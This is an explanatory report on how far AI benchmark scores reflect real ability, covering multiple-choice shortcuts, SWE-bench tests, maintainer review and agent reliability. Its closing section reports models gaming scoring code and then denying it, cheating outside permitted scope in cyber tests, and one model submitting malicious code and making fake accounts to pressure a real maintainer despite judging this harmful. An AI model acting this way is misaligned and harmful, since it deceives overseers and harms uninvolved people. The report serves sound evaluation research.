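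Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately, so their scores on the full questions may have come largely from the options. When they reasoned first, they did clearly better with the question.

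The researchers then read 180 choices-only traces on ARC, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. They found these strategies:

- Recalling facts about the options, for example that living things need energy to survive.
- Eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass.
- Noticing a pattern, for example that three options are non-renewable resources.
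- Guessing the hidden question and answering it.
- Using a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number.

In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. The model considered whether the question was about metals, decided that renewable resources were more likely, and chose trees. Among traces that tried to guess the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where the model picked the correct answer and 9% of cases where it didn't. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Superficial cues were more common in failures on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

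Balepur, Desai and Rudinger conclude that choices-only success isn't always a flaw, since inferring a missing question takes skill. The contrast between 83% and 9% is weaker support for this than it seems, because picking the correct option could lead a model to invent a matching question, rather than the other way around. A model that picks trees for a bad reason and then invents a question to fit its choice will probably also write something about renewable resources. If trees is the correct option, that question is likely to match the real one.

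The researchers checked whether the traces reflect how the models chose. Models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 correctly identified a model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers also altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one or replacing it with "banana", and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These checks rule out traces that are unrelated to the answer, but a model could still settle on an option first and then argue for it. The researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

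Whether guessing the question is part of the skill being tested depends on the test. ARC tests grade-school science, and a model has to know that trees are renewable to make the inference at all. For the same reason, Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker program doesn't count a choices-only success as a shortcut if the model guessed the right question. The same success would be much more damaging for LogiQA, which tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from a passage, because a model that never saw the passage can't have done that. Guessing the question is of little use for open-ended work, because it depends on an examiner having already put the right answer on a short list.

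Traces from the same questions with nothing hidden are more relevant here. The models still recalled facts, eliminated options and noticed patterns among them. They also used superficial cues, but usually after they had solved the problem. In a question about a turtle, for instance, a model remarked that some of the listed speeds were implausibly fast. This suggests that these models do work on the problem and use the options as an aid, though again only if the traces accurately record their reasoning.

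### Newer models and a judges' exam

The most thorough replication on 2026 models uses an exam for Ukrainian judges. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) collected 11,990 four-option questions with official answers and first gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, eight times per question in random orders. Haiku was right 38.3% of the time. It answered 1,419 questions correctly all eight times, when fewer than one would be expected by chance.

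Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions, which is below chance, but stronger models could still answer many of them from the options.

| Model | Correct without the question | Expected from letter habits | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
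| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |

The third column shows why a raw choices-only score can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions, and A was correct for 29% of them. Its preference for A would by itself give a score of 28.7%, so its actual score of 29.2% isn't evidence that it used the content of the options. The other 12 models, apart from Haiku, scored within 2 points of what their letter preferences alone would give.

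One of the questions is about what children under 14 may legally do by themselves, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of Ukraine's civil code. Recognizing that wording requires legal knowledge but no understanding of the question. Simple quotation doesn't explain the results, though, because a search for each option's opening words in 280,059 Ukrainian legal texts picked the correct option for only 12.8% of all the questions.

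The exam has been public since July 2024, so models may have memorized it. To test this, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it, since nobody can derive an examiner's invented wrong answer from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure. But when the question was removed, neither model did better on those items than on others. Ovcharov didn't report this test for GPT-5.6, the model with the highest score.

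Reasoning didn't account for the results either. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step significantly improved its accuracy when it had the question but not when it had only the options. This agrees with Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, and it suggests another explanation for Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better at exploiting options. They compared different models, and the reasoning models may have known more.

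When Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance means the options still contain clues to the answer, because a test-taker could avoid whichever ones look right. Only the format of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, kept choices-only accuracy near chance. Its options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, and without the question both GPT-5.6 and Sonnet scored 22.8%, slightly below chance.

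Even GPT-5.6 needed the questions for much of its score. On a sample of 400 questions from the filtered set, it got 95.8% right with the question and 52.4% without it, so it answered at least 43% correctly only when it could read the question. For the rest, it may have worked out the answer or recognized it, and we can't tell which from the two scores.

The problem also appears in video benchmarks. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy, including lucky guesses, when given the question and options but no video. Shuffling or relabeling the options made little difference, so a preference for certain letters is an unlikely explanation.

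### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies directly measures how often a current model picks an option because it looks right when the question is also in view. An experiment could do so by combining the paired questions of Balepur and Rudinger with the written answers of Raman and colleagues:

1. Write new four-option questions, so that no model can have memorized them. Show a model only the options, in several orders, and keep the questions where it consistently favors the correct one.
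2. For each set of options, write a second question of similar difficulty to which a different option is the answer.
3. Have the model answer both questions with the options in view.
4. Have it answer both without options, and grade the written answers by answer matching. This checks that the second questions are no harder than the first.

If the model could write correct answers to 60% of the questions in both groups, its scores when given options would depend on what it did with the other 40%.

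| What the model does when it can't solve a question | Original questions | Second questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 70% | 70% |
| Picks the option it favored without the question | 100% | 60% |
| Uses the question to rule out two distractors, then guesses | 80% | 80% |

A real model would probably mix these strategies, but the scores could still separate them. Any drop from the original questions to the second ones would be the share of questions on which the look of the options decided the answer. If there were no drop but both scores were above 70%, the model would be using the options to help it reason about the question, which is legitimate in an exam but impossible in most real work, where there are no options. If both scores were about 70%, multiple choice, once corrected for guessing, would have measured what the model can do without options. Testers would have to repeat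 the first step for every model because, as Ovcharov's filter showed, options that don't reveal the answer to one model can reveal it to a stronger one.

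## What a passed test says about whether the software is usable

A model working on a SWE-bench task writes a patch instead of picking from options, but a pass only shows that the patch gave the expected results on the tested inputs. People who want to use the patch need it to work on other inputs too. They also need the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, to accept it.

### A patch that passes without fixing the problem

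One SWE-bench task comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to a set of points, and the issue asked for it to handle missing values. The natural fix is to drop any point that lacks an x or y value. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent instead removed missing values from the x and y columns separately, and added a check that stops the program with an error if the columns then differ in length.

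The patch passed because the benchmark's test uses only data in which x and y are both missing. The table shows how the patch would handle five invented points on the line y = 2x.

| Missing values | x column | y column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y of the third point | 1, 2, –, 4, 5 | 2, 4, –, 8, 10 | Correct curve |
| x of the third point | 1, 2, –, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Error message |
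| x of the second point, y of the fourth | 1, –, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6, –, 10 | Wrong curve, no error |

Yu and colleagues exposed the fault with a test like the second row. The third row is worse, judging by their published code. Both columns have four values left, so the check passes, but the function now pairs an x of 3 with a y of 4 instead of 6. The user gets a chart with no sign that the curve is wrong.

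Yu and colleagues' UTBoost looks for such gaps as follows:

1. It collects the agents' patches that passed a task's original tests.
2. GPT-4o reads the issue, the code and the original tests, chooses where new tests belong, and writes dozens of versions of them.
3. Software runs the new tests on the agent's patch and on the developers' own fix. If the results differ, UTBoost flags the task.
4. Two of the researchers review each flagged case and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

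The last step is necessary because two correct patches can behave differently wherever the issue leaves a choice.

UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 (15.7%) were wrong. An agent that had passed all 26 tasks would on average lose about four, or 0.8 percentage points of its total score. This correction is small, but the top agents had similar scores, and together with repairs to the program that reads the test results, it changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries.

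These figures are a minimum, because an error is counted only if GPT-4o generates a case that the original tests missed. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wang and others in which 7.8% of passing patches failed further tests that the developers had written, and 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' fix, though only some of those differences would be errors.

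### Two ways for an agent's score to be wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions that a benchmark for agents has to meet. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The PolyFit test fails on outcome validity. A multiple-choice question that a model can answer from the options alone fails on task validity, because the model can choose correctly without the ability being tested.

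Their clearest example of poor task validity is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognize this. An agent that always returns an empty response therefore passes these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline part, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Outcome validity often fails because the test inputs are badly chosen. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast low-level functions, runs each function on automatically generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that gaps in these inputs inflated scores by 31 percentage points. Suppose a function should leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

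Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On one of the ten, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. For benchmarks that grade code with unit tests, they recommend that people check the tests and that the benchmark's makers measure test quality, for example by the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. Measuring this share on the developers' fix would miss the PolyFit gap, because the line that raises the error exists only in the agent's patch. Measuring it on the agent's patch would show that no test reached that line.

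### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

Better tests catch more bugs, but they can't measure whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which the maintainers review and either merge into the project's code or send back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's judgment.

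METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of its patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four passing patches all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

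Four patches are too few to establish a merge rate. If maintainers accepted half of all passing patches, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), avoids most of these problems. METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

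METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without telling the maintainers which patches these were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other, or with their projects' past decisions, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50% after this adjustment.

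After this adjustment, the test-based scores were still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted figure assumes that maintainers would reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, which seems reasonable but is hard to check.

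Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the test score clearly rose, but the share of patches maintainers would accept hardly did. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality.

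METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
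| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' judgment, because its code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench has few very short or very long tasks, so METR had to extrapolate. METR trusts only the general finding that tests overstate the time horizon by a lot. Still, the table shows that two models with similar pass rates could differ considerably in how much usable code they produce.

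The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. However, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so some of that variation may come from how strict those reviewers were.

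In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn reviewers' requests into tests, so that nobody has to read each patch. They started from real review comments and kept only the requests that software can check, which excluded matters such as naming, formatting and documentation. Language models then planted bugs in 75 Python projects so that a similar request would apply to each repair. In one task, a function that exports a table of data silently accepts a data type it can't handle. The functional test checks that the repaired function raises an error, and a separate constraint test checks that the error message names the data type.

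Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34%) broke the task's constraint, even though the benchmark states each constraint in words. Every task in the benchmark allows this failure, because He et al. kept a task only if they could construct a repair that passed the functional test and violated the constraint. The 34% therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary patches would annoy a reviewer. The result does show that some of the failures METR's maintainers noticed are objective enough for software to detect, if somebody writes the test.

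### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, although it had screened the tasks for tests that reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that distort scores in opposite directions.

Many tests were still unfair. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a good solution doesn't need. For example, one issue was a request for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a patch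 that solves the problem under any other name fails immediately.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the issue did not mention. One SymPy task describes a single missing root in an equation solver, but the developers' original fix dealt with three separate issues, and the tests cover all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, where unfair tests are bound to be common. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI has estimated. If all 82 were impossible, a model could not honestly score above about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the remaining differences between leading models would then reflect something other than ability, such as noise.

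METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair failures. They looked at failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one. The sample was small and not random, but the result may also be consistent with OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a test could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good. A patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults.

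OpenAI's second reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns to try to elicit memorized text. All three reproduced some fixes or task descriptions in detail. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task and its solution when given only the task's ID.

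Unfair tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't simply cancel out, because a model that remembers the developers' solution also knows the arbitrary details that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. On such a task, a model that remembers GitHub code well will pass where a capable programmer who has never seen the solution would probably fail.

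OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests have weaknesses too, and that its own benchmark wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

### Grading for what a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which combine unit tests with rubrics that cover, for example, style, the quality of the model's own tests, and whether the patch changes things it should leave alone.

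Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted score for the whole rubric. A patch with slightly clumsy code might therefore score 80%, while an elegant patch with a serious bug would score zero. Because no patch can score more than 100%, the share of patches that meet every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the model's average score. If a model scores 45%, at least 45% of its patches were mergeable by these criteria, and probably somewhat more.

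The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Its most important addition is what Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) calls thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent finds and fixes that one too. The prompts deliberately omit such requirements, while many coding benchmarks specify exactly what the program must do.

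At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 49.1% for that model, the best result in its comparison. The stricter grading also spread the models out. Grok 4.7 trailed Opus 5.5 by 7 points on the previous version and by 17 on this one. Cognition's table shows the model SWE-2 falling from third place to sixth out of eight.

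FrontierCode has better content validity than SWE-bench because the people who decide what to merge also chose the grading criteria. That doesn't establish its predictive validity. A rubric written in advance by one maintainer is still a proxy for reviewers' judgments of a particular patch, and METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. The company that runs FrontierCode also sells a coding agent, so an outside check of the benchmark's scores against real merge decisions would be valuable.

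### What happens in companies and open-source projects

Results from actual use are the most direct evidence of predictive validity, although they are harder to interpret than a controlled review. Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl cite an analysis by Li and others of 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to 61,000 projects. Acceptance rates were between 35% and 64%, compared with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rejected code may have been good, since maintainers also close pull requests because they don't want the feature or have no time. People may also have discarded the worst patches before submitting the rest, which would raise the acceptance rate. The figures are therefore consistent with METR's finding that test scores overstate acceptance, but they can't be used to measure by how much.

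In an earlier METR trial, benchmark scores failed to predict even whether AI would save time. In early 2025, the best models could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, yet experienced open-source developers in the trial, working on projects they knew well, were slower when they used AI. Those models are now old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much time current ones save. It does show that a benchmark result leaves out the time people spend on prompting, checking and correcting.

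*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives a more favorable picture. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise. If much of the new code had passed its tests but was badly broken, reverts should have become more common.

The unchanged share of reverts is good news for anyone who uses tests together with human review, but it doesn't validate tests by themselves, because reviewers may have caught the bad patches before merging. Reverts also miss some problems. Developers can repair a faulty change with another change, and code that is merely hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later. The developers had an explicit target for output, so they may also have split their work into smaller pull requests. And if the share of reverts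 stays the same while the number of pull requests doubles, the number of reverts doubles too.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether software reached its users. According to MIT Sloan's account of their research, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match the extra activity. At the upper figure, developers would be producing more than twice as much activity per release. Some of this may be useful, since a release can contain more improvements. But if other work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build, now limits how much software people ship, models that pass more tasks may add little to that amount. Pass rates would then be a poor predictor of how much software gets finished, even if every passing patch were flawless.

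### Progress on tasks that are hard to score

Models are getting better at more than passing tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's results for public models up to November 2026. On mostly software tasks, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the longest had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This counts against the strongest form of the worry about tests, which is that developers train models on tasks that software can grade and no other skills improve.

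Performance on such tasks was still lower. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and that the models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Neither task is ordinary programming, so the results are better evidence about research judgment than about whether a patch is ready to merge.

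Newer models, like larger ones, tend to be better at nearly everything. Test scores and code quality can therefore rise together from one year to the next even when the scores don't show which of two current models writes better code, as GPT-5's results with METR's maintainers illustrate.

### Data that would settle the question

None of these studies follows the same patches from test to review to later use. A study that did could work as follows:

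1. Choose open issues that nobody has fixed yet, so that no model can remember the solution. Have developers write tests from the issue alone, before they see any patch.
2. Have several agents and several programmers each write a patch for every issue, with one chance to revise it after comments.
3. Send all the patches, including those that fail the tests, to at least two maintainers who don't know who wrote them.
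4. Merge one of the accepted patches for each issue, chosen at random, and follow it for a year. Record reverts, later bug fixes to the same code, and the hours that maintainers spend on it.

Including the failed patches would show how much a pass changes the chance of acceptance. If maintainers accepted 50% of passing patches and 5% of failing ones, a pass would be a useful sign but no guarantee. If they accepted 50% and 40%, a buyer could learn almost nothing from a pass. Human patches reviewed under the same conditions would show how much of the rejection rate comes from the strictness of reviewers.

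Test scores are a reliable way to choose between agents only if maintainers accept a similar share of each agent's passing patches. Suppose agent A passes the tests on 60% of the issues and maintainers accept 70% of its passing patches, while agent B passes on 70% but maintainers accept only 45%. A then produces acceptable code for 42% of the issues and B for about 32%, although B has the better test score. The study would also have to test each agent with the scaffold that people use. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Gorinova and colleagues list scores for Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% to 79.8%, depending on the scaffold.

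Random merging would be the hardest part to arrange, since few projects will let a researcher choose what goes into their code. Companies could get a rougher answer from their own records, which often show whether a patch passed its tests when the developer submitted it, how many rounds of review it needed, and whether anyone later removed it. Those records seldom include several agents' attempts at the same issue, so a company would have to set up that comparison, perhaps for a few hundred issues.

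## What benchmark accuracy says about an agent's reliability

When a maintainer merges an agent's patch, it shows that the agent succeeded once. Someone who wants to leave the agent to work alone also has to know what it will do on the next hundred tasks. Benchmark accuracy is an average over tasks, often from a single run of each, and it merges or omits several things that matter here:

- Consistency: whether an agent that completes a task today would complete it again tomorrow.
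- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a customer words a request differently or a database returns its columns in a new order.
- Recovery: whether it notices and repairs a failed step.
- Stopping and asking: whether it reports a problem or asks for help when it can't complete the task.
- Staying within instructions: whether it uses only permitted means.

A failed recovery usually lowers accuracy, but the score doesn't show that recovery was the problem. Using forbidden means can even raise the score.

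### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. The table shows what happens if each agent tries every task eight times and A's attempts are independent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with at least one success | Almost 100% | 80% |
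| Tasks with eight successes | 17% | 80% |

The second row is pass@8, the measure HumanEval made familiar. The third is pass^8, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed in *τ-bench* as a measure of reliability. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, its chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ, and pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. For agent A, 0.8⁸ is about 0.17.

A is more useful to a programmer who can check each result and run the agent again. B is better for unattended work, provided that its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, but running each task twice would, because B would get the same result both times on every task, while A would do so on only 68% of them.

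In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. Those figures are out of date, but testers still use the measure.

### From one question to ten steps

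Guessing on multiple-choice questions adds a further error when people use a score to predict how an agent will do on longer tasks. A model that solves 80% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score 85% on average. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each as hard as one of the questions, and a mistake in any step ruins the result. Using the test score, the predicted chance of success is 20% (0.85¹⁰). But the agent has no options to guess from in this task, so the prediction should use the 80% solving rate, which gives 11% (0.80¹⁰). The five points gained by guessing nearly double the predicted chance of success over ten steps and more than triple it over 20.

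Real agents can do much better than this because they test their work and try again. An agent that noticed 90% of its failed steps and retried each one once, again with an 80% chance of success, would complete each step 94.4% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80) and the whole task 56% of the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models succeed half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, which is hard to explain without such corrections. If a task like that had 100 steps and no mistake could be repaired, a model would need 99.3% accuracy on every step to succeed half the time.

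Retrying only helps if the second attempt can turn out differently. Agent B gains nothing from it because it fails the same tasks every time. A model that has misread its instructions may also write a test with the same misreading, and its faulty code will pass. Errors that occur together do harm when someone relies on a second attempt or a second model to catch the mistakes of the first. But they aren't always harmful. If all ten steps succeeded or failed together, the task would succeed 80% of the time.

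An agent can also do worse than 11%, for example if the steps get harder as it has to keep track of more earlier work. If its success rate started at 80% and dropped two percentage points at each step, it would complete only 3% of ten-step tasks.

### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

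They ran each task five times, reworded its instructions five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a second model checked the record for broken rules.

| Dimension | What they measured | Results for recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar actions and similar cost on every run | Little improvement |
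| Robustness | Accuracy under changed conditions compared with normal accuracy | Near the maximum for tool faults and new formats, uneven for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | The match improved, but the separation improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how badly | Markedly fewer violations |

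Accuracy rose substantially over these two years, but an overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because a rare catastrophe would barely affect it.

The slow rise partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so agent A would get 0.36, while agent B would get 1, as would an agent that failed every task. If a new model solves a task half the time and its predecessor never solved it, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, although users are better off. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The definition keeps reliability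 separate from accuracy, as they intended, but the chance of repeated success can change while the consistency score stays flat.

The robustness results are more surprising, because most models handled broken tools well but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. However, the fault test measures how well an agent recovers from a tool's errors, which is only weak evidence of how well it recovers from its own.

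An agent's reported confidence can help people decide which results to check. If an agent succeeded on 80% of tasks and reported 80% confidence after every one, its confidence would match its success rate perfectly but wouldn't help anyone find the failures. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at separating successes from failures. Faulty benchmarks also distort measures of calibration. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents looked better calibrated on the corrected set of airline tasks than on the full set, since a wrong answer key makes justified confidence look like overconfidence.

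The results come from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and one scaffold for each. That is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, but it is still good evidence that the parts of reliability don't improve together. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that every part has improved.

### What models answer and what they do

Asking a model what it would do may be an unreliable test of whether it will stay within its instructions, even though it is an easy one. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gave early evidence of this. Models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores, yet disavowed such strategies when asked.

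The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, studied cheating on its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or took a prohibited action. A second model read the records and may have missed some cases. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

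A more serious case followed within days. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, running with open internet access and some safety filters off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

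Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. The right course was to stop and report this. But on an impossible task, a pass-or-fail grader gives an agent zero whether it reports the problem or attacks a stranger.

AISI published its analysis in October 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, compared what models said about the attack with whether they carried it out:

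1. They went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had it summarize its work so far, as agents routinely do on long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet.
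4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

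Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Even so, Mythos 5 would have received credit for sound judgment on a test that scored its answers, although that judgment didn't govern its actions.

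Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%.

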